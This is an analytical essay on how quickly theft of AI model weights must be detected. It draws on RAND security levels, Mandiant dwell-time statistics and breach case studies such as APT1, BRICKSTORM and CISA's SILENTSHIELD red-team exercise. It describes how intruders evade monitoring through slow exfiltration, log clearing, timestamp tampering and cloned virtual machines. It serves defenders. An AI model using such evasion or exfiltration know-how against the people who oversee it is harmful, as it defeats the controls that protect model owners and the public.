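# How fast would detection of AI model weight theft have to be? The evidence from attacker dwell time and breakout speed

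## What has to be detected, and before what?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them or more, and each sets how strongly one part of a calculation affects the next. The weights and the architecture (the plan of which calculations follow which) together make up the model. Training is slow and expensive, but running the trained model, called inference, is cheap. A study of weight security by the research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of generating a thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at less than half a cent.

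A thief who copies the weights therefore doesn't have to pay for training, collect data or spend years researching better methods. According to RAND, the thief needs only two more things: hardware for inference and the architecture, which is a small piece of information that many employees know and that a thief might work out from the structure of the weights anyway. The stolen copy then runs without the owner's monitoring or restrictions, and nobody can recall it. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time as having already leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

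Stealing weights leaves the owner's copy in place, so nothing goes missing that would reveal the theft. A defender can hope to detect the intruder or the exfiltration, which is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a network. RAND puts frontier models, the most capable of their day, in the range of terabytes and assumes that this size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Unlike a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise, a terabyte of weights takes time to move, and somebody may notice during the transfer.

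### One theft from start to finish

The times in this example are invented, but the stages are typical. At 9:00 on a Monday, a thief phones an employee, talks them into giving up a password, and logs in to their laptop. This is called first access. The laptop holds no weights. According to *Why “Breakout Time” Is Critical to Your Security Strategy*, by the security company CrowdStrike, the first machine an intruder compromises is almost never the one they need. At 9:30 the thief uses a login saved on the laptop to enter a second machine. Moving like this from one machine or account to others inside the same network is called lateral movement.

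Over the next twelve days, the thief maps the network and collects permissions. At 9:00 on the second Saturday, the thief reaches an inference server, a machine that holds the weights and uses them to answer users' requests. The thief spends six hours preparing the copy by finding the right files, splitting them up and choosing a route out that looks ordinary, then starts sending at 15:00. At the fastest speed the thief will risk, a full copy will take ten hours, finishing at 1:00 on Sunday.

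At 19:00 an alarm goes off about unusual outgoing traffic. The analyst on the weekend shift wonders whether it is a backup job and calls a colleague, and at midnight they cut the connection. By then, nine tenths of the file is out.

Four clocks ran during those two weeks.

| Clock | Starts at | Stops at | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | first access | first move to another machine | 30 minutes |
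| Dwell time | first access | first detection of the intrusion | 12 days 10 hours |
| Copy time | first byte sent | last byte of a usable copy sent | 10 hours |
| Response time | first valid alarm | transfer actually blocked | 5 hours |

Copy time is the size of the copy divided by the outgoing data rate. The word "usable" matters in that row because RAND thinks even a quarter of some models' weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. If so, the two analysts were hours too late. For now, we assume the thief needs all the weights.

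If the analysts take seven hours instead of five, they cut the connection at 2:00 on Sunday, an hour after the last byte has gone. The breakout time is still 30 minutes and the dwell time is still 12 days and 10 hours, so the failed theft and the successful one would look identical in the statistics that security companies publish on these two measures.

These statistics were designed for other purposes. To calculate dwell time, investigators use logs and other traces to work out when an intruder first got in, then count the days until someone found out. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, publishes a median every year, and its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives 14 days for 2025. That figure measures how long access went unnoticed, so it doesn't show when the intruder took anything. An intruder with 14 days may have taken everything on the first evening, or may have searched for the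 full two weeks and found nothing worth taking. Dwell time also ends at discovery no matter who reveals the intrusion, even if it is the attacker, in a ransom note.

Breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system, indicates how little warning a defender may get. While the intruder is on one laptop, the defender can end the intrusion by isolating it. After that, the defender has to search an unknown number of systems. In 2018, when the average breakout time was 1 hour 58 minutes, CrowdStrike set a response target based on it. *The 1/10/60 Minute Challenge* gives the target as one minute to detect an attack, ten to understand it and sixty to contain it, a total of 71 minutes. For 2025, CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes among criminal groups, which is less than the target allowed for containment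 alone. But an intruder who breaks out quickly may still spend months searching for the weights, and breakout time doesn't measure how long it takes to copy them.

Dwell time and breakout time barely apply to some thieves. A researcher whose job already gives access to the weights doesn't need to move from a compromised laptop to other systems, and their first access is hard to define. Their timeline begins with preparing the copy. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

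### The condition for stopping the copy

What decides the outcome is a race. Pick any moment on the thief's timeline. Let *T* be the time the thief still needs, from that moment, to get a usable copy out. Let *D* be the time from the same moment to the first valid alarm, and *R* the response time. The defender keeps the weights if

*D* + *R* < *T*.

In the example, if we count from the start of sending, 4 hours plus 5 hours is less than 10 hours. If we count from first access, 12 days 10 hours plus 5 hours is less than 12 days 16 hours. The margin is one hour either way, because moving the starting point adds the same amount to both sides.

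The choice of starting point makes it easier to see how much an early alarm helps. If somebody had spotted the strange login on the first Monday, the company would have had more than twelve days to respond, and even a slow response would have been enough. A company that monitors only its outgoing traffic gets no warning until the data is moving, and then it has to detect the theft and respond before the copying finishes.

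This way of thinking is older than the worry about AI models. The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, published formulas of this kind for practitioners, and in a later magazine article Schwartau explains them with a jewellery shop. The shop window gives no protection worth the name, since one hammer blow ends it. The alarm notices within a second. Then somebody has to dial the police (20 seconds), the police have to judge whether the call is real (20 seconds) and send a car (20 seconds), and the car has to get there (one to four minutes). Robbers who know this give themselves two minutes. His condition for a secure shop, or a secure network, is

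*P* > *D* + *R*,

where *P* is protection time, the time that the safe or the glass or the firewall holds an attacker up. This is the condition above with *P* in the place of *T*.

Schwartau was pessimistic about measuring *P* for computer networks. A bank vault is rated by how many minutes it can withstand a torch of a given heat, but nobody can rate a firewall that way. He therefore advises setting *P* to zero for networks and using only the exposure time, *E* = *D* + *R*. In his example, it takes 10 seconds to detect an attack, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes to get that person to a keyboard and two more to fix the problem. The exposure time is 9 minutes 10 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

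The old model fits weight theft better than it fitted the networks its author had in mind. For most computer crime, the time available to the defender is a guess, because nobody knows how long a password or a firewall will hold, and zero is a sensible value for both. With stolen weights, a defender can calculate the minimum time needed to send a known number of bytes through a line of known capacity, and can lengthen it by capping the rate at which data leaves. Suppose data leaves at rate *r*, a usable copy has size *S*, detection takes time *D* from the first byte, and response takes time *R*. The thief gets away with *r* × (*D* + *R*) before the block, so the defender stops the theft in time if that amount is smaller than *S*.

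*R* deserves as much suspicion as *D*. Schwartau calls reaction a completely overlooked part of security and says that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. He has also seen companies nearly come to a halt during an attack because nobody had decided beforehand who was allowed to do what. This problem would be acute at an AI company, because cutting off an inference server also cuts off paying customers. An analyst alone on a Saturday evening, unsure whether the traffic is a backup job, has good reason to call somebody first. Schwartau's remedy is to get management to agree in advance that a given alarm leads to a given action, so that staff can act first and explain afterwards.

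### Which thief?

All the times in the inequality depend on the attacker. An amateur hacker and a foreign intelligence service differ in how fast they work, how well they hide and how long they are willing to wait. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it is set against | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
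| SL1 | amateurs | hobbyists; experienced hackers firing at random |
| SL2 | professional opportunists | skilled individuals; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, able to mount over a hundred such operations a year |
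| SL5 | top-priority operations of the most capable states | the handful of targets such a state cares about most |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for. For SL5, it says only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most such operations, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the rest. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system would seriously hinder a determined top state.

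For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks a company needs, and each level includes the measures from those below it. At SL2, a company logs every sensitive interaction with the weights and keeps a qualified response team on call around the clock, which bears on *R*. Substantial detection requirements start at SL3, where RAND wants continuous automated anomaly detection. This is software that raises an alarm when activity departs from its normal pattern, such as a jump in throughput, unusually long connections, many more connections than before, or a model putting out large amounts of material that isn't human-readable text. The software should add up behaviour across all of a user's sessions, and across all users in a given period, so that a thief can't avoid detection by splitting the theft into small pieces. People also check samples of incoming and outgoing traffic by hand.

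SL3 also includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has any reason to touch. They are attractive because the alarm comes while the thief is still searching, which leaves defenders the full copying time in which to respond. However, RAND notes that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective.

At SL4, the company switches from looking for suspicious activity to keeping a short list of well-understood kinds of communication, and anything not on the list raises an alert until someone explains it. The monitoring logs go to a separate network through hardware that passes data in only one direction, so an intruder who controls the servers still cannot edit them. This protects *D* from a thief who would otherwise erase the evidence during the theft.

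At SL4, RAND also asks for what it calls time-buffered review of changes to the code through which people and programs reach the weights. At least 24 hours must pass between proposing such a change and putting it into effect, so that several people have a chance to see it and block it. The rule does not hold outgoing data for inspection. RAND is concerned about an attacker who controls several employees' machines and uses them overnight to propose and approve a malicious change. The rule adds a day to *T* on that one route, but it doesn't reduce *D* or *R* and does nothing against a thief who can use the code as it stands.

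Those 24 hours are the only duration in RAND's monitoring measures for SL3 and SL4. The measures describe in some detail what should trigger an alarm, but they don't specify how soon it must be raised.

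## How long do intruders go unnoticed, and what does the median leave out?

Since 2010, Mandiant has published statistics from its investigations on how quickly organisations find intruders. The median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, which means about half of the intruders in the 2025 cases went unnoticed for more than two weeks.

These cases include both fast and slow intruders. Criminals who want a ransom move quickly, and Mandiant found that groups that break in on behalf of others now hand over the access within a median of 22 seconds. Spies work more slowly, and Mandiant gives a median dwell time of 122 days for cyber espionage and for North Korean IT workers, almost nine times the overall figure.

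The IT workers use stolen or invented identities to get well-paid remote jobs and earn money for the North Korean regime. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), they have mostly done the work their employers gave them, but they often gain enough access to change code and administer network systems. In several cases in the second half of 2024, they also stole proprietary data and, after their employers discovered and dismissed them, threatened to publish it unless the company paid. Of all the intruders in these statistics, they most resemble the insiders who worried RAND's experts.

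Mandiant writes that "both of these categories had a median dwell time of 122 days", and Jurgen Kutscher, who heads its consulting business, uses almost the same words in the announcement (Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*). The plain reading is that the spies and the IT workers each had a median of 122 days. It would be a slightly odd coincidence for two separate medians to match to the day, so 122 days may instead be a single median for the pooled cases. The median for the two groups together is 122 days under either reading, because if half of each group stayed less than 122 days, so did half of the total. The median for spies alone is less certain. If the cases were pooled, it could be 200 days and the IT workers' could be 70. The plain reading is better supported, so 122 days is the figure to use for spies, with that reservation.

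### Who notices, and when

Mandiant also records who first noticed each intrusion.

| Who noticed first | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware, 2024 | Ransomware, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 43% | 52% | 30% | 41% |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 43% | 34% | 21% | 15% |
| The attacker, who told the victim | 14% | 14% | 49% | 44% |

The ransomware figures for 2024 come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Executive Edition* (2025). Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them, usually in a note. Someone who steals model weights to run the model has no reason to send such a note. If we leave out the cases in which the attacker told the victim about the intrusion, 40% of victims in 2025 learned of it from an outsider.

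Organisations tend to learn of intrusions later when outsiders tell them. For 2025, CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives a median of 9 days when the organisation noticed the intrusion itself and 25 days when it was told by an outsider. The 25-day figure probably excludes messages from the attackers, such as ransom notes. In 2024, Mandiant reported a median of 26 days when outsiders such as the police told the organisation, 5 days when the attacker did, and 11 days for the two combined. Attackers' messages made up only a quarter of those external notifications, yet including them cut the median by more than half.

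A median also reveals nothing about the longest cases, for which we need the whole distribution. Mandiant gives these shares.

| Dwell time | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 15.0% | 43.3% | 45.1% |
| 8 to 30 days | 16.0% | 22.7% | 17.6% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36.0% | 22.3% | 23.9% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 13.0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 1 to 5 years | 18.0% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 years or more | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

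In 2024, when the median was 11 days, more than one intruder in eight had been inside for over six months, and one in 200 for five years or more. Between 2023 and 2024, the shares of shorter and longer cases grew and the share lasting 8 to 30 days shrank, but the median changed by only one day. For 2025, Mandiant reports slightly fewer discoveries within a week and more cases lasting between one week and six months.

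### How much of the fall is due to ransomware?

The median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 205 in 2014, 146 in 2015, 78 in 2018, 24 in 2020 and 10 in 2023. (It rose slightly in 2017, from 99 days to 101, which Mandiant overlooked when it called the 2024 increase the first since its reports began.) On the face of it, defenders have become about forty times faster at noticing intruders.

The median may also have fallen because ransomware became more common. A ransomware attack ends its own dwell time because the attacker wants the victim to know about it. If such attacks make up a growing share of cases, the median falls even if nobody gets better at finding intruders who hide. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* made this argument about Mandiant's figures for 2021. The overall median had dropped to 21 days, but the median for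 ransomware in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East and Africa was four days, and 8% of all investigations still involved stays of more than a year and a half. The steepest recent drop, from 56 days in 2019 to 24 in 2020, may have the same cause. The press release that announced it, reprinted as Security MEA's *FireEye releases the FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2021 report* (2021), also listed the proliferation of ransomware among the year's main trends.

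Suppose an investigator handles seven cases in the first year. Four involve spies and three involve other intruders who don't announce themselves. In the next two years the same seven cases turn up again with the same dwell times, and the only change is that ransomware victims also start to call.

| | Spies (days) | Other quiet intruders (days) | Ransomware (days) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
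| Year 1 | 80, 120, 200, 300 | 10, 20, 40 | none | 80 |
| Year 2 | 80, 120, 200, 300 | 10, 20, 40 | 3, 5 | 40 |
| Year 3 | 80, 120, 200, 300 | 10, 20, 40 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 10 |

The median falls from 80 days to 10, even though nobody catches the spies any sooner. It would still be 10 if the spy who stayed 300 days had stayed 600 in the third year.

However, the example only gets down to 10 days when ransomware is nearly half of the caseload. In 2024 it was 21% of Mandiant's, which is closer to the second year of the example. We can use Mandiant's own distribution to limit the size of the effect. In 2024, 62.7% of all cases came to light within 30 days. Even if every ransomware case was among them, removing those cases would leave 41.7 percentage points out of 79, or 53%, within 30 days. The median for everything except ransomware was therefore at most 30 days, compared with 11 days for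 all cases. In 2018 the median for all cases, including any ransomware, was 78 days. Ransomware can therefore account for at most 19 of the 67 days by which the median fell between 2018 and 2024.

Criminals who steal data and extort the victim without encrypting anything also reveal themselves, and they accounted for a further 11% of cases in 2024. If all of these cases also came to light within 30 days, then only 45% of the remaining cases did, and the median for the remainder is more than a month. It is about seven weeks if the cases that lasted one to six months were evenly spread over that range. On this extreme assumption, attackers revealing themselves would explain about 40 days of the 67-day fall. The rest of the fall needs another cause. So does most of the fall before 2018, if SecurityWeek is right that the rapid rise in ransomware came after that year.

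The mix of cases also matters for the median's recent rise from 11 to 14 days. Between 2024 and 2025, ransomware fell from 21% to 13% of Mandiant's investigations, according to CSO Online, while espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the attackers Mandiant observed. With fewer quick cases and more slow ones, the median would have risen even if defenders had found every type of intruder as fast as before. Kutscher writes that the rise likely reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. Mandiant's own report attributes it to the number of spies and North Korean IT workers, which is the safer explanation given the change in the mix.

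### Has detection improved anyway?

When Google Cloud announced Mandiant's median dwell time of 10 days for 2023, it called the result a big win for defenders, even though it acknowledged that factors such as ransomware help push dwell time down.

The best evidence for this view comes from intrusions that organisations discovered themselves, because this group excludes attacks revealed by a ransom note, which counts as an external notification. The median for these cases was 56 days in 2015, 50.5 in 2018 and 10 in 2024. Some ransomware remains in the group, since victims sometimes notice the attack before receiving a ransom note. But if victims found 30% of ransomware cases themselves in 2024, and ransomware was 21% of all cases, it made up only about 15% of internal discoveries. The same calculation gives about 10% for 2025. These shares are too small to bring the median down from 50 days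 to 10.

The share of intruders who stayed for more than six months also fell, from 32% in 2018 to 13% in 2024. If we remove every extortion case from the 2024 figures, with or without encryption, and assume that none of them lasted that long, the 2024 share is still only about 20%. Either defenders are catching quiet intruders sooner, or Mandiant's remaining cases now include more intruders who are easy to find. We can't tell which from the published shares.

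The increase in internal discoveries from 43% to 52% in 2025 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the share had been higher before. Mandiant's clients discovered 62% of intrusions themselves in 2017 and 59% in both 2018 and 2020, but only 37% in 2022. A high share of internal discoveries is also compatible with slow detection, since the clients who discovered intrusions themselves in 2017 took a median of 57.5 days.

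The 9-day median for internal discoveries may also be a poor guide for an AI company worried about a foreign intelligence service, because the companies it describes found mostly ordinary criminals. In the same year's records, the typical spy went unnoticed for more than thirteen times as long.

### Cases and days that are missing from the record

The figures so far cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, that had ended by the time Mandiant counted them, that left enough evidence to date them, and whose victims hired Mandiant. Each condition distorts the figures, and not always in the same direction.

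Dwell time statistics leave out intruders who are never discovered. These include a thief who copies the weights on the third day, deletes the traces and leaves, and a spy who stays for as long as the network exists. Leaving out such spies makes the median too low, because they are the best hidden. The term "dwell time" hardly fits the thief who leaves after three days, but the defender has failed just as completely. Nobody knows how many undiscovered cases there are. If there is one undiscovered spy for every three on record, the true median is the stay that only a third of the recorded spies exceed, because the undiscovered spy's stay counts as longer than all of theirs.

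Intrusions that are still going on are missing for a different reason. Mandiant sorts its cases by the year of the investigation, so a spy who broke in during 2025 and stays until 2027 will enter the statistics in 2027 at the earliest. This doesn't skew the median as long as the number of break-ins is steady, because long cases from earlier years replace the long cases still to come. If the number is growing, the median comes out too low. Suppose half of all spies stay for one month and the other half for two years, and the number of break-ins doubles each year, from 100 in 2023 to 400 in 2025. The discoveries in 2025 will include roughly 200 short stays that began that year and 50 long ones that began in 2023, so the long stays will make up only a fifth of the recorded cases. Growth like this is plausible, since espionage groups doubled their share of the attackers Mandiant saw between 2024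 and 2025.

Conversely, the median dwell time rises when defenders find more old intrusions. In 2017 the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175. Stuart McKenzie, a vice president at Mandiant, was disappointed by the rise but said companies had uncovered more intruders who had been active for several hundred days, which was good but increased the dwell time (reported in Bisson, 2018).

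Break-ins are hard to date because investigators can't trace an intrusion further back than the surviving evidence goes. Mandiant calls it standard for companies to keep logs for 90 days, but cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy espionage tool, had an average dwell time of 393 days. Mandiant also describes attackers who clear logs and disguise when they changed a file. Scott Runnells, a technical director at Mandiant, told SecurityWeek that as dwell time grows, "some of the more critical data falls out of the records". In 34% of the intrusions of 2024, Mandiant could not work out how the attacker had got in. It may still have been able to estimate the date of some of them, but the share gives an idea of how often evidence from the start of an intrusion is missing.

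Lost logs can only make a stay look shorter than it was, and their effect on the overall median of 14 days is small. If a spy stayed for 300 days but the oldest surviving trace is 90 days old, the case is recorded as 90 days, which is still above that median. Errors like this do lower the median for espionage cases, because 90 days is below that median of 122. Still, about half of the recorded espionage cases lasted 122 days or more, so investigators must often find evidence older than the usual 90 days of logs.

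The medians also depend on who hires Mandiant. A company that spots an intruder within ten minutes and locks the account has little reason to pay for an outside investigation, and if many such cases are missing, the published medians are too high. This is the only distortion that makes defenders look slower than they are. It may be large for ordinary criminals but is probably smaller for spies, since a company that discovers a foreign intelligence service in its network has good reason to call for help, even if it made the discovery early. Large technology companies with their own investigators may hardly appear in the sample, and it's hard to guess whether their absence raises or lowers the medians.

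The mix of clients in a sample can also change a great deal from one year to the next. FutureCIO reported that in the Asia-Pacific region, the median dwell time for intrusions that outsiders or attackers revealed fell from 137 days in 2020 to 16 days in 2021. This probably reflects a different set of victims rather than warnings that came more than eight times faster. Any comparison of two neighbouring years, including the rise from 11 days to 14, deserves some of the same doubt.

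Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) offers a partial check from another firm's cases. It draws on more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries, investigated by the company's own response team, Unit 42, and describes attackers who are moving faster and damaging victims' businesses sooner after first access. This is compatible with Mandiant's rising median, which measures the time until someone discovers the intrusion, not the time until the attacker does harm. Harm and discovery are close together in ransomware attacks but can be months apart when a file is stolen. Attackers as a whole can therefore be getting faster at doing damage while the quiet ones go unnoticed for longer.

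For spies, then, most of the known distortions make the published figure too low, so the true median is more likely above 122 days than below it. A skilled attacker needs far less time. Mandiant's red teams, who break into clients' networks to test them, take five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives, according to Google Cloud. A spy who worked at that pace and went unnoticed for the median time would have about sixteen weeks left over. To catch such an intruder before the copying starts, a defender would have to notice them within the first week. Organisations did so in 45% of Mandiant's cases in 2024, but excluding ransomware and other extortion, the share may have been as low as 19%.

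## How long have state intruders stayed, and what exposed them?

Individual cases reveal more than Mandiant's 122-day median about what spies do inside a network and what exposes them. One of the oldest cases is still the most useful for thinking about model weights, because the thieves took terabytes of data.

### APT1

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes a group of hackers that had broken into at least 141 organisations since 2006. Mandiant traced the group to Shanghai and concluded it was a unit of the Chinese army. The hackers usually got in by sending an email that seemed to come from a colleague. Its attachment or link installed a backdoor, software that lets an intruder send commands from outside. The backdoor opened the connection from inside the victim's network because firewalls are better at blocking incoming connections than outgoing ones. The group then packed files into compressed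 archives, sent them out of the network and came back later for more.

APT1 took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim in ten months. RAND estimates that frontier models are terabytes in size, so thieves had already moved that much data out of a company more than a decade ago. The average rate was about 21 gigabytes a day, or two megabits per second, which is less than one high-definition film stream needs.

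The total for all victims is much less certain. Mandiant's summary states that APT1 stole hundreds of terabytes, but the report later says only that the group "likely" did, based on the number of victims and the amount it could take from one of them. Even 200 terabytes would require an average of 1.4 terabytes per victim. Nobody can check this for most victims, because APT1 deleted its archives after sending them and everyday use of the machines overwrote the remaining traces. Some victims also cared more about securing their networks again than about finding out what they had lost. APT1 took files from a wholesale company for two and a half years, and Mandiant doesn't know how many.

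Mandiant adds that the monitoring already in place "rarely records or identifies the data theft". It had an interest in saying this, because it sold its own security products and promoted them in the report. But intruders took 6.5 terabytes from one network over ten months, which suggests that nobody there was watching outgoing traffic closely.

APT1 kept its access to 91 of its 141 victims for a mean of 356 days. The mean leaves out the other 50 victims because the group was still active there or Mandiant couldn't tell when it had last been active. Unlike dwell time, it measures how long the group had access, whether or not the victim had noticed. The longest stay was at least 1,764 days, or four years and ten months. If that victim is one of the 91, that stay alone raises the mean by about 16 days.

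### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers working for the Russian state got into the process SolarWinds uses to build and update Orion, so customers installed the hackers' code along with a routine update. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* counts nine US government agencies among the victims. FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant at the time, was also a victim.

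In late November 2020, FireEye's staff investigated an alert that someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, recalls in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* that the alert had a severity rating of zero. People often buy new phones, but FireEye still checked with the employee, who hadn't registered one. The Record reports that investigators then traced the intrusion back to a SolarWinds server.

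By then the intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months, though not every day. In Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*, Mandia describes a three-hour visit, then a gap of a week, then another visit of a couple of hours. An intruder who keeps to that pattern is active about 2% of the time. A tool that looks for suspicious activity has little to find the rest of the time, so FireEye may have had only a few days' worth of activity to detect over those months.

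The Record also quotes Senator Mark Warner, who believed the intrusion would still have been undetected if FireEye hadn't disclosed it. If he was right, nine government agencies learned of the intrusion because a private company asked about a phone.

### Volt Typhoon, BRICKSTORM and F5

Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, breaks into critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2024), and its partner agencies reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. This is a minimum for the longest stays, and we can't infer a typical stay from it. The group logs in with valid accounts and uses tools already on the victim's machines, so defenders have little malicious software to find. An intruder who only wants to keep access also has little need to send data out, so a five-year stay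 is weak evidence about how long someone could copy a large file unnoticed.

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor used by hackers with suspected links to China. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes Mandiant's investigations of BRICKSTORM intrusions at law firms, technology companies and providers of online software and office services. The mean dwell time was 393 days, about three times the median for espionage intrusions. A few very long stays can raise a mean, so the typical BRICKSTORM intrusion may not last three times as long. Kutscher writes of "dwell times of nearly 400 days", which sounds more like a maximum.

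The intruders install the backdoor on appliances such as firewalls and the servers that run virtual machines. Most appliances can't run endpoint detection and response, the software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack, and many security teams don't have a complete list of the appliances they own. In at least two cases, the intruders used their access to clone virtual servers that held passwords. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside never started, but they could still read the files. In a log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruders deleted the clone 28 minutes after they started making it.

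The intruders stole source code by logging in to the victims' internal code repositories with valid passwords and downloading whole repositories as ZIP files. A thief with the right login would steal model weights in much the same way, except that weights are much larger.

Several victims found BRICKSTORM by searching their backups for file patterns typical of it. This method works only after someone has found the same tool elsewhere and described it. In several cases, the backdoor was already gone from the live systems and remained only in the backups. Even after one victim began investigating, the intruders installed another copy with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead.

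Intruders reportedly used BRICKSTORM at F5, which makes BIG-IP, a system that directs and protects traffic for many large organisations. F5 learned of the intruders on 9 August 2025, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors. They had long-term access to the systems on which F5 develops BIG-IP and took parts of its source code and information about security flaws that F5 hadn't yet fixed. F5 doesn't say how much data they took.

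F5 told customers that the hackers had been inside for at least 12 months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). According to Claims Journal (2025), people whom F5 had briefed told Bloomberg that the intrusion began in late 2023, which would make the stay about 20 months. They said the hackers entered through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against company guidelines. The hackers then moved to the servers that run F5's virtual machines and did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people briefed called this a typical way to outwait companies that delete their logs after about a year.

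Neither the notice nor *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), a set of answers from F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, explains how the company discovered the intrusion. Burger admits that F5's controls were "strong in some places and not in others". F5 has since put endpoint detection software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own corporate network.

| Case | Length of stay | Kind of figure | First sign | What the intruders got |
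|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | 356 days | mean of 91 victims, length of access | differs by victim | up to 6.5 terabytes from one victim |
| APT1, longest stay | at least 1,764 days | maximum | — | — |
| SolarWinds, at FireEye | several months | one victim | the victim's alert about a new phone | the ability to log in as an employee |
| Volt Typhoon | at least 5 years | minimum for the longest stays | — | footholds in critical infrastructure |
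| BRICKSTORM | 393 days | mean | for several victims, a search of backups | emails, passwords, source code |
| F5 | about 20 months | one victim, from unnamed sources | F5 doesn't say | source code, details of unfixed flaws |

### Why the famous cases run long

These cases are a poor guide to how often spies stay for a year, because people mostly write about intrusions that were long or did great damage. Almost every figure in the table is well above Mandiant's median for espionage.

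Reports occasionally mention attempts that failed at once, usually as an aside. On 18 April 2012, APT1 sent Mandiant's staff an email in Kevin Mandia's name, inviting them to discuss a press release. It came from a free webmail account and linked to a file that would have installed a backdoor. Mandiant describes the email to show what such messages look like. Nobody clicked the link, so the attempt isn't counted in the average of 356 days.

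The cases also overlap. F5 hired Mandiant to help investigate its breach and may be one of the victims counted in the 393-day average. Mandiant produced the figures for both APT1 and BRICKSTORM, and its parent company discovered the SolarWinds intrusion, so much of what we know about long stays comes from one firm and its clients. All the cases except SolarWinds involve groups linked to China.

### SILENTSHIELD

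A test that starts on a known date avoids some of these problems. CISA has a red team that attacks organisations to test them, and has legal authority to look for weaknesses in federal systems without warning. In its SILENTSHIELD exercises, the team imitates a foreign state's hackers for months without telling the defenders, partly to measure how long real hackers could stay. It then reveals itself and helps the defenders improve.

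CISA describes one such exercise, which began in early 2023 at a large civilian agency of the US government. It lasted about eight months, and the defenders didn't officially know about it for the first five.

The team got in by two routes. It exploited a known flaw that the agency had failed to patch in a web server, which gave it access to a group of Solaris servers. It also sent phishing emails to employees who dealt with the public, and one of them gave it access to a Windows workstation. On a shared drive, the team found a file left behind by a former employee, containing passwords for several powerful accounts. The passwords for two accounts the team later used had not changed in over eight years. The team eventually controlled the agency's whole Windows network and moved from there into another government organisation's network.

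One afternoon, a bug in the team's software caused 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's tools didn't flag it as unusual. CISA doesn't say how much of this traffic was outgoing. If all of it was, a thief who sent the same amount every day would need 125 days to steal a terabyte, about the median time that spies in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed. At APT1's average rate, a terabyte would take 47 days.

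Once it had reached its first goals, the team tried to attract attention. It used a wider range of methods, many less sophisticated, and never deleted the system logs. When CISA told the agency's security operations centre, which is responsible for spotting attacks, about the intrusion, the centre did not appear to be investigating. The five months therefore reflect how long CISA chose to wait, and the defenders might have needed much longer to detect the intrusion themselves.

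CISA writes that the defenders never detected the team during the first phase, but its own details suggest that parts of the defenders' agency did notice something.

- The agency's endpoint software detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the program from the phishing email. Staff didn't always check these alerts as part of their daily work.
- System administrators spent weeks looking into odd network behaviour on the Solaris servers. They captured outgoing traffic and examined the server that the team was using to send commands. The security operations centre knew nothing about it. The red team could see what the administrators were doing, so it reinstalled its software under a different file path and connected through a different server.
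- The agency's forensic specialists wrote a report on the original break-in to the Solaris servers, but they only looked at the vulnerable machines. They missed the team's spread through the rest of the network, and they left out the administrators' investigation.

The agency had valid alarms, so its greater failure was in the response. A short *D* didn't help because *R* had no end. FireEye, by contrast, followed up an alert with a severity of zero. A rule that somebody must read every alert and tell the people in charge would have helped the agency more than better detection software.

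The red team also changed the dates on its files, which misled the agency's analysts about when the breach had happened. Any dwell time they reported would include that error.

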